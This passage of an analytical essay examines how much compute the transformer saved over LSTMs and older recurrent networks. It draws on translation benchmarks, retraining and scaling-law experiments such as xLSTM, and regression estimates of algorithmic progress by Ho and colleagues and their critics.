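For German, the highest ratio between any two systems in the paper is 55, so Christiano's 100 is right only to the nearest power of ten. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimates 20- to 50-fold from the same results, but its lower figure uses the training compute of the English-to-German ConvS2S ensemble, 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as that of an English-to-French system.

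The fairest comparison is between single networks where the transformer is at least as good as the older system. The ratios are then 3 to 7 for German and 5 to 7 for French. They understate the gain at equal quality, because the transformer scored higher in every case. They also depend on when each group stopped training. For example, the mixture of experts had almost reached its final French score halfway through training, and stopping there would have halved the ratio.

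### The compute saved since 2014

A better approach is to fix the quality and ask how early in its training the transformer reached it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with data from the training runs, which Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's inventors, gave them. On English to French, the base transformer matched the 2014 encoder-decoder of Sutskever and colleagues about 20 per cent of the way through its run. The saving was therefore

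4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

For GNMT, they took 68 per cent of the big transformer's run and got

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9.

The 4.0 × 10¹⁹ is about five times OpenAI's estimate for one 2014 network, so it presumably covers the ensemble of five that scored 34.8. Counting operations, those five networks took only 1.1 × 10¹⁹. But the figure for the transformer is too high by a similar factor. With operation counts for both, the saving is

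1.1 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 9.8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 56.

The estimate of an about 60-fold saving in arithmetic therefore holds up, but self-attention accounts for only part of it. The rest comes from other advances over three years, including subword units and the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues, and from using one network instead of five.

The ninefold saving over GNMT comes closer to isolating the transformer's effect, but it is based on GPU time, so it includes both a saving in arithmetic and better use of the chips. Both figures may also reflect better training techniques, which a recurrent network could have used.

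### A recurrent network with the newer techniques

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested how much those techniques mattered. They worked at Google, and six of the transformer's eight inventors were among them, so they had little reason to play down its advantage. Starting from GNMT, they built a recurrent network called RNMT+ with three techniques that the transformer also used:

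- multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side
- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside each layer in a stable range
- label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct word.

They also rearranged the LSTM layers and made all GPUs update the weights together, whereas GNMT's GPUs had updated them independently. The GPU-hours below are the number of GPUs multiplied by the reported training time.

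| System | BLEU, English to French | GPU-hours | BLEU, English to German | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | – | 24.67 | – |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 1,440 | 27.26 | 272 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 1,920 | 27.94 | 768 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 3,840 | 28.49 | 1,280 |

The recurrent network slightly outscored the big transformer on both tasks. The transformer scored lower than it had in 2017, mainly because Chen and colleagues scored the output differently and did not average the model's weights over the last part of training.

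RNMT+ took 1.7 to 2 times as many GPU-hours to train as the big transformer, but it used less arithmetic. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters. For a pair of 50-piece sentences, a prediction took 28.1 billion FLOP with RNMT+ and 31.2 billion with the big transformer. After adjusting for the number of passes through the training text, RNMT+ used about 8 per cent less arithmetic for French and 18 per cent less for German.

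The whole difference in GPU time therefore came from how well the networks used the chips. Each GPU processed 30 sentence pairs per second with RNMT+ and 50 with the big transformer. Multiplying by the FLOP per pair gives

30 × 28.1 billion ≈ 0.84 × 10¹² and 50 × 31.2 billion ≈ 1.56 × 10¹² FLOP per second,

so the transformer did about 1.9 times as much useful arithmetic per GPU. (This counts only the predictions, but learning multiplies both figures by about three.) Chen and colleagues made up for the slower training by using 32 GPUs instead of 16. For a laboratory with enough GPUs, the transformer's speed was a saving of money more than of time.

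"The Best of Both Worlds" tested RNMT+ at only one size, so nobody knows how well a smaller version would have done. The base transformer came within 1.3 BLEU of RNMT+ for German with about a fifth of the GPU-hours and a third of the arithmetic. RNMT+ also had more bidirectional layers than GNMT, so its lead of 2 to 4 BLEU over GNMT is not due to training techniques alone.

Removing one technique at a time gives some idea of what each contributed to English-to-French translation. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 BLEU and the big transformer lost 0.2. With a single attention operation instead of several, RNMT+ lost 0.6 and the transformer lost 0.9. When the GPUs updated the weights independently, RNMT+ lost 1.3 and the transformer's training became unstable. Neither network trained stably without layer normalisation.

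### Which parts of the transformer mattered

*How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) added the transformer's parts to a recurrent network one by one, until only self-attention was missing. All the networks had six encoder and six decoder blocks, and each score is an average over three English-to-German runs. The test set is from 2017, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Network | BLEU |
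|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 23.8 |
| With multi-head attention | 24.4 |
| With position markers | 24.1 |
| With layer normalisation | 24.0 |
| With attention to the source in every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| With feed-forward layers | 26.7 |
| Transformer | 27.6 |

The recurrent network gained 2.9 of the 3.8 points that separated it from the transformer. Replacing its recurrence with self-attention added the remaining 0.9, or about a quarter of the gap. Domhan also trained a stronger recurrent baseline, which passed its previous output back into the decoder and scored 25.5. Self-attention accounts for 0.9 of the 2.1 points between that baseline and the transformer, or over 40 per cent. For Latvian to English, it accounted for about a fifth of the gap between the weaker baseline and the transformer.

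The encoder benefited more from self-attention than the decoder. A network with self-attention in the encoder and recurrence in the decoder scored 27.4 BLEU, almost as high as the full transformer. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for French, where a transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12 BLEU and an RNMT+ encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92.

The two studies disagree about whether a recurrent network can fully match the transformer. Domhan used small networks, with 256 units on this task, and did not report training times, so the results provide little evidence about compute. Chen and colleagues used much larger networks and adjusted the training procedure to suit RNMT+. Self-attention accounts for none of the improvement in quality in Chen and colleagues' experiments and about two fifths of it in Domhan's.

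Most of the rest came from methods that also worked with recurrence. The feed-forward layers and attention in every decoder layer together raised the score of Domhan's recurrent network by 2.7 points. Researchers could have added both to the recurrent translators of 2015 or 2016 without faster chips, although the extra layers would have lengthened training. This is evidence that recurrent translation was still partly limited by ideas in 2017.

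Neither study tested how the comparison changes with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later estimated that the transformer had a far larger advantage over LSTMs in language modelling, about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and growing with scale.

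## Old architectures retrained in later scaling experiments

The translation comparisons used only one or two sizes of network, so they can't show whether the transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. That is the important question for the 1990s and 2000s, when researchers had thousands of times less compute. Later researchers trained both LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, on the same data and with modern software.

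### Early and late words

Kaplan and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 1,024-token sequences from web pages and compared networks with the same number of weights, not counting the vocabulary tables. Networks of equal size use roughly the same compute when trained on the same amount of text.

The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less accurately, as one would expect from networks with a fixed-size state.

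Much of this advantage would not have shown up on the tests of the period. The billion-word benchmark and the translation systems both used single sentences, so nearly every word came near the start of its context. A researcher who had tried a transformer language model on that benchmark in 2013 might have seen only part of its benefit.

### Different slopes in speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured how quickly each architecture improves with compute. They worked on speech at Amazon, with 23,000 hours of voice commands, and trained networks to predict the next moments of sound from the preceding ones. For both architectures, the best loss achievable with compute C followed

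L(C) = L∞ + (k / C)^α,

where k and α are fitted constants and L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute one spends. L∞ came out at 0.306 for both, which suggests that it is a property of the recordings and not of the network. The exponent α was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. To halve the part of the loss above L∞, an LSTM therefore needed 64 times the compute and a transformer 34 times.

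The LSTMs did better at small sizes, and the transformers overtook them as the networks grew. This is a clear case of a scale-dependent innovation, although the experiment used speech rather than text. The LSTMs were stronger than those of the 1990s, with layer normalisation, connections that skip layers, and depth that increased with width.

### The main experiment on text

The most direct test for language is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

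They trained three families of model on the same web text:

- LSTMs with a single layer and 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, based on the tuned LSTM of Melis and colleagues
- modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters
- early transformers, which were the same except that four components went back to older versions: the activation function, the normalisation, the position markers and the schedule for the size of weight updates.

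Gundlach and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter. For each family, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They removed dropout because it worsened performance with this much text. At one width, the best LSTM had a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

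They put the unavoidable loss at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest, using the best results at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

| Model | Loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later components save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81).

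### Why the gain grows with compute

A single number can't describe a gain that changes with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where a transformer trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an LSTM trained with compute C.

Its form follows from the two power laws. Suppose the avoidable loss is a × C^−α for the LSTM and b × C^−β for the transformer. Equal performance means

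a × C^−α = b × (C/f)^−β,

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the power is positive and the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the early transformer, the power, 1 − α/β, is about 0.25, so the gain rises 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

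In this definition C is the LSTM's compute. A historian would rather fix what a laboratory could spend on a transformer, B, and ask how many times more an LSTM would have needed. The same algebra gives

g(B) = (a/b)^(1/α) × B^(β/α − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × B^0.328.

The figures Gundlach and colleagues give for particular years appear to be of this second kind, since f(C) is well below them. They estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and extrapolate to 352-fold at 2023 levels (1.3 × 10²² FLOP). The 352-fold figure is for early transformers trained as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, with too little text for their size. Correcting the balance between size and text multiplies the advantage by another 3.7.

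### What a transformer would have been worth in 2003

The 2003 language model of Bengio's group took about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. With that budget, the formula gives

g(4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10.

The formula implies that an LSTM would have needed ten times the compute to match an early transformer trained on the 2003 budget. This is an extrapolation, because that budget is slightly below the range of the fit. The formula gives a factor of less than 3 for the largest translation network of 1997, which used up to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, but that is far outside the range. It gives about 80 for one 2014 network by Sutskever and colleagues, roughly the published figure for 2017.

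These fits imply that the transformer would have reduced the compute needed by a much smaller factor in 2003 than in 2017, which counts against the idea that a single missing invention held the field back by decades. But a tenfold saving was still equivalent to about four years of growth in training compute at the 2003 to 2014 rate of 1.8-fold a year. An 80-fold saving was equivalent to only about three years at the 2014 to 2016 rate of fourfold a year. Measured in years of compute growth, the transformer would have saved about as much in 2003 as a decade later.

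At the 2003 budget, perplexity on the fitted curves is about 240 for the LSTM and 140 for the early transformer, so the benefit would not have been hard to notice. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook scale-dependent innovations in small experiments. Their curves suggest that this was a real danger at the scale of a 1997 network, but no longer at the scale of a 2003 network.

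However, at 40 tokens per parameter, the calculation assumes that a run of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP uses about 160 million tokens, more than ten times as much text as Bengio's group used. It also assumes the early transformer is trained with an optimiser and other techniques that did not exist in 2003.

### How far to trust the slopes

Everything beyond the measured range depends on the gap between 0.067 and 0.089, and the range is short. By the usual rule, the largest LSTM run took

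6 × 20.5M × 820M ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP,

so the LSTM's curve rests on roughly a tenfold range of compute. Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure extends the line another five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their full estimate for 2023, which includes the better balance of model size and training text and several smaller innovations, is a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. Changing the gap moved that estimate to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The same change has little effect on the value for 2003, which is close to the measurements.

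A less obvious problem is that about 94 per cent of the largest LSTM's arithmetic for each token went into scoring the vocabulary. The model was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its word table held 19.3 million of its 20.5 million weights, and the LSTM layer held only 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, scoring the vocabulary took less than half of the arithmetic, because the transformers gained layers as they grew wider while the LSTMs always had one layer.

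By 2016 researchers could avoid most of the output layer's arithmetic by sampling the vocabulary. The large LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues also had more than a hundred times as many recurrent weights as the largest LSTM here. Sampling would have removed up to 94 per cent of the LSTM's arithmetic but less than half of the transformer's. It also makes learning noisier, so the actual reduction in compute would have been smaller. Still, part of the measured gap probably comes from the output layer rather than from recurrence.

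Gundlach and colleagues tested a second LSTM layer and found that it worsened results at every size and lowered the exponent. That supports their choice of a single layer for networks this small, but it is weak evidence about networks a hundred times larger. They also acknowledge that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and that better settings could change the exponent. Researchers took years to find good settings for large transformers.

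The LSTMs also had no attention, which was typical of language models before 2017. But recurrent translation models had used attention since 2014, and the transformer used only three to seven times less GPU time than those models. So some of the 77-fold gain came from attention, which researchers already had, not from removing recurrence.

The length of the training sequences could have biased the result in either direction. Training passed the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer used sequences of 128, which could have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But Kaplan and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and longer sequences would have favoured the transformer.

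### Do other studies find different slopes?

Several studies found that architecture hardly changes the scaling exponent. Hestness and colleagues measured nearly the same exponent for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent designs, which share the limit of a fixed-size state, and measured how performance improved with more data, not more compute.

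In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which need scale to show their value, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They classify the transformer as compute-dependent but did not train an LSTM to test this. They rely on the speech study by Droppo and Elibol for evidence that LSTMs outperform transformers at small sizes.

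They did test later changes to transformers, at about 50 and 110 million parameters. Each gain is the factor by which a change reduced the training needed to reach a given loss, so a gain below 1 means the model needed more training with the change than without it.

| Change | Gain at 50M | Gain at 110M |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position markers | 1.87 | 1.35 |
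| Both, with a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention, which skips most positions | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Keys and values shared between attention operations | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The last two changes helped more in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their value when the model roughly doubled in size, so they depended on scale too. It is hard to say from only two model sizes whether either trend would continue.

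Layer normalisation is the most relevant case for the period. When it was introduced in 2016, an LSTM with it needed only about 60 per cent of the usual training steps. Because it helps small networks this much, it could have been useful before large computers were available.

### Recurrent networks redesigned with hindsight

If recurrence itself was the barrier, recurrent networks should still lose to transformers when people design them with today's knowledge. Several groups have tried.

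Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, changed the LSTM as little as they could while making it possible to train in parallel. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates depend on the previous state, so the network can't compute them in advance. Feng and colleagues made the gates depend only on the current input. They also removed the output gate and the separate context, which left

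hₜ = fₜ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ zₜ,

where the forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the new content zₜ all come from the input xₜ.

A program can compute all the gates at once. What remains is a chain of steps of the form h → ah + b, with every a and b already known. Two such steps in a row make another of the same form:

h → a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

The program can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For 512 words, this takes about nine rounds instead of 512 steps. Computer scientists described this method, called a parallel scan, in 1986 and 1990, before the LSTM existed.

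On 512-word sequences, this minimal LSTM ran a training step 235 times faster than an ordinary LSTM. The speedup would be smaller against PyTorch's optimised LSTM, which Feng and colleagues did not use. They wrote both models in plain PyTorch, a standard programming library. In a small test on Shakespeare's works, the minimal LSTM reached a loss of 1.555 per character after 625 training steps, while a transformer took about 2,000 steps to reach 1.547.

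With this simplification, a gate in the first layer depends only on the current word, not the context, so the minimal LSTM relies on having several layers. On a task that required copying selected items from a sequence, its accuracy was 38 per cent with one layer, 86 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three. Feng and colleagues used older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory and could not test the design at a large scale.

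The parallel method in *ParaRNN* allows gates that depend on the previous state, but it usually requires a lot of computation. To reduce this, the Apple researchers simplified the LSTM so that its recurrent connections no longer mix different units. Three rounds of approximation were then enough. Their large networks were therefore closely related to the 1997 LSTM but not identical to it.

#### A larger memory

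The strongest results come from xLSTM, a redesign by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors. The version that the group scaled up replaces the list of numbers in the LSTM's memory with a table. In essence, it updates the table by

Wₜ = fₜ Wₜ₋₁ + iₜ vₜkₜᵀ

and reads it with a query. This is the rule of Schmidhuber's 1991 fast-weight network with the gates of an LSTM added. The gates depend only on the input, so training can run in parallel.

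*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. The scaling exponents were nearly equal, at 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for transformers, when both were trained on 22 tokens per parameter.

The next table gives f(C) for each of the three pairs of exponents. The exponents themselves cannot be compared between rows, because the data differ and Beck and colleagues did not subtract an unavoidable loss in this fit.

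| Study | Recurrent network | Exponents, recurrent and transformer | Change in the transformer's relative efficiency for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | 0.067 and 0.089 | 1.8-fold |
| Droppo and Elibol | Deep LSTM, speech | 0.167 and 0.197 | 1.4-fold |
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM | 0.047 and 0.050 | 1.15-fold |

The transformer's advantage from scale was smaller when the recurrent network was better. Three studies with different data can't prove a trend, but they suggest that the old LSTM scaled poorly because of its particular design rather than because it was recurrent.

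Beck and colleagues had some reason to favour xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe developed for it. The texts in the main runs were also long, at 8,192 tokens each, and a Transformer needs a lot of computation to compare every token with every earlier one at that length. xLSTM stayed ahead at 2,048 tokens, but its saving in computation would almost disappear for the 50-word sentences of early translation systems. The important result for the historical question is that a recurrent network could keep pace with a Transformer at all.

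*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the LSTM fell behind in language modelling mainly because its memory was small. An LSTM with 1,000 units stores about 1,000 numbers in its state, and doubling that number roughly quadruples the recurrent weights. A table with keys and values of length 100 stores 10,000 numbers with far fewer weights. The LSTM's small memory would also explain its trouble with later words in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues.

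Mishra and colleagues built a recurrent network that stores its memory as a matrix and, like Elman's 1990 network, passes its state through a non-linear function at every step. They combined it with attention layers in a model of 7 billion parameters. Perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than with Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design without that non-linearity, even though the new network's memory was a third of the size.

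Attention is still useful, however. Recurrent networks do worse than transformers at retrieving a specific detail from a long text, which is why many current systems, including the best models in this study, combine recurrent and attention layers. Networks that are easy to train in parallel also lose an ability that older recurrent networks had in principle. The simplest ones provably cannot keep track of some sequences of changes, such as repeated rearrangements of five objects, in arbitrarily long texts.

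#### Recurrence or missing know-how?

These results suggest that language modelling did not have to wait until someone abandoned recurrence. The main parts of xLSTM's memory (the fast-weight rule, the parallel scan and gates) had all been published by the end of the 1990s, but nobody had combined them in a large language model, which is evidence that know-how was missing.

xLSTM borrows heavily from the transformer. It alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, normalises the values passed between them and takes text split into pieces of words. Researchers learned the value of this combination from many training runs on fast hardware. Parallel training would have brought little benefit on a 1997 workstation.

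By 2014, hardware was no longer that kind of obstacle. The smallest runs in Beck and colleagues' study used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ that Sutskever and colleagues used for one translation network. With that much compute and the methods of 2024, a laboratory could have trained a recurrent language model as good as a transformer trained with the same compute. There is little evidence about whether the much smaller amounts of compute available in the 1990s would have been enough. The Shakespeare test used few training steps, but it ran on a GPU and measured only how well the networks predicted characters in one author's text.

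## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Retraining old networks is slow, and experiments so far have covered only a few designs. A faster approach is to collect published results and use statistics to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI or MIT, did this for language models from 2012 to 2023. They released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version, with somewhat different numbers, later that year.

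They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers. They had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training text for 231 of these models. Every model had a score on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103.

### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues took a scaling law for transformers and added the publication date:

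L = E + A / (N e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β.

L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The two exponentials are new. Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. If n were 0.1, a network published ten years after the reference date would perform like a network from the reference date with about 2.7 (e) times as many parameters.

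Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years. The preprint's coefficients work out at n ≈ 0.06 and d ≈ 0.90, which gives

ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years,

or between eight and nine months. On these figures, nearly all the progress came from making better use of text. But the data could not pin down n and d separately. Fits with a high value for one had a low value for the other, and only the combined rate was statistically significant.

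Ho and colleagues could not estimate E precisely from the data either, so they set it to zero in their main analysis. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

### Halving every eight months

The preprint's preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. After correcting errors in the data, Ho and colleagues got 6.1 months from the same version. Pooling different forms of the equation gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5.

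The well-known figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation from this rate. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halving times of 7.5 months, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues date the gain from 2012, but Ho and colleagues start in 2014, the year of their earliest model with known training compute. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. At 22.5 months it would be only 28-fold, and at 1.7 months it would be an absurd 10¹⁹-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of the interval and point out that no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

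### Dividing the credit

To divide the improvement in perplexity between compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Suppose an old network has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 80, better methods alone would lower it to 90, and both together would lower it to 50. The credit for the 50 points depends on which change comes first:

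| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 | 30 |
| Methods first | 40 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, so compute gets 60 per cent of the credit. But that share can't be used to answer either counterfactual question about whether a period was limited by compute or by ideas. In the example, more compute with the old methods adds 20 of the 50 points, and better methods with the old compute add 10. The other 20 points require both, and the Shapley value splits them equally between compute and methods.

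Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training text account for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. These are some of the comparisons in the revised paper:

| Comparison | Larger models | More text | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
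| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |

The algorithms' share in the second row is only 18 per cent, even though the transformer appeared between those two models. The equation has no term for architecture, so this share reflects two years of average algorithmic progress, whatever researchers invented in those years. The shares are therefore of little use for judging any particular invention or short period.

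The estimated shares also depend on which models are compared. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a similar regression on 809 models from 2022 to 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier, but only 32 per cent of the variation among all the models.

### Three estimates of the transformer's value

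In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. In the preprint, they estimated the reduction at 4.6 per cent, equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the revised paper, they estimated it at 5.4 per cent, or 9.6 times the compute (interval 4.3 to 34.5). The often-quoted range of 3x to 46x comes from the preprint, but the revised paper's summary still gives it.

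The interval is wide partly because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, cutting it by 5.4 per cent takes three times the compute. If the exponent is 0.025, the same cut takes nine times the compute. The estimates also assume a compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, far above any in 2017, though the revised figure falls only to 8.4 at 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute a third figure, 60x, to Ho and colleagues. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper contains that estimate. The likely source is the 61-fold saving that the paper quotes from Hernandez and Brown, which covers three years of progress in translation, not the effect of one architecture on language modelling. Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 77x as slightly larger than previous ones, but it is about eight times the central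 estimate in the revised version of Ho and colleagues' paper.

### Time and compute rise together

Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year and loss falls by 5 per cent a year. Growth in compute could explain the whole fall if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.037. But the exponent could also be half that size, with better methods equivalent to another fourfold increase in compute each year. If every model lay exactly on the trend, no statistical method could tell these explanations apart. Ho and colleagues list this correlation between compute and time among the main limitations of their study.

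The fit therefore relies on models that deviate from the trend, such as small and large models published in the same year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that these comparisons can mislead too. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date, but their methods differ, and a laboratory may decide how much compute and text to use after seeing how well its methods work.

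If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to text and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If better methods let laboratories use less text, the fit overestimates that rate. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and text sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. A true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and as 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much methods differ between laboratories.

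Whitfill thinks either direction is possible but finds a hint that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate d equals the fitted yearly decline divided by β, so with the experimental value it falls from

0.036 / 0.04 = 0.90 to 0.036 / 0.37 ≈ 0.10,

a factor of nine.

This divides the yearly rate of progress by nine, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. The total gain shrinks much more, from 22,000-fold to the ninth root of that, or about threefold. A threefold gain in nine years is hard to believe, since the transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained needed 8 to 29 times less compute than LSTMs.

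The two values of β also measure different things. The experimental value describes only the loss above an unavoidable minimum, whereas Ho and colleagues set that minimum to zero. If the true minimum is well above zero, their β and their yearly decline are both too small, and the errors largely cancel in d. Dividing their decline by the experimental β corrects only the error in β. Ho and colleagues also tried estimating the minimum, and the halving time hardly changed, but they considered the estimate poor. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons. The argument about selection still holds, but the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

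*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

### What counts as an algorithm

In the equation, algorithmic progress is any improvement that model size, corpus size and the choice of benchmark can't explain. Some of those improvements have little to do with algorithms in the usual sense. Splitting words into pieces, for example, lowered the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent, so this change alone looks like more than three years of progress. By their rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent of the reduction from algorithmic progress.

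The main analysis also ignores repeated passes through the training text. It counts only the size of the corpus, though some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass, the halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, or to 1.7 if they assumed a single pass wherever a paper gave no number. The 1.7-month estimate was not statistically significant.

The data are also selective. Researchers tend to publish models that beat earlier ones, and when a paper contained many models, Ho and colleagues favoured those with the lowest perplexity. The data set therefore probably omits old designs that were trained with a lot of compute and then abandoned, although these would be among the most useful observations.

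Many groups also tuned their models for the same small benchmarks for years. About 98 per cent of the models were trained on a benchmark's own training text. A gain on such a benchmark may come from a better method, a longer search for good settings, or choices that happen to suit that test. For example, Melis and colleagues tuned an LSTM with about 1,500 training runs. The architecture was old, but the improvement would count as algorithmic progress in the equation.

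Better training text also counts as algorithmic progress, because the equation includes only the amount of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that this makes "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Data quality probably matters less for the years before 2017, when most groups working on a benchmark trained on the same text.

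### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues' equation applies the same n and d to all models published on the same date, whatever their size. This assumption fails if a method's benefit depends on compute, as the retraining experiments suggest it does for the transformer.

If nobody invented anything after 2017 but laboratories kept increasing their training budgets, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs trained with the same compute would still grow each year, because it increases with scale. An equation in which efficiency depends only on the date would show this as steady algorithmic progress, even though only the amount of compute had changed.

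Gundlach and colleagues calculated how large this effect could be. They took a single transformer design with a mixture of experts and let its training compute grow at the historical rate. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rose by about 63 per cent a year. It did not rise relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture of experts halved the compute needed at every size. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline, and part of the apparent progress over time requires both the transformer and growing compute.

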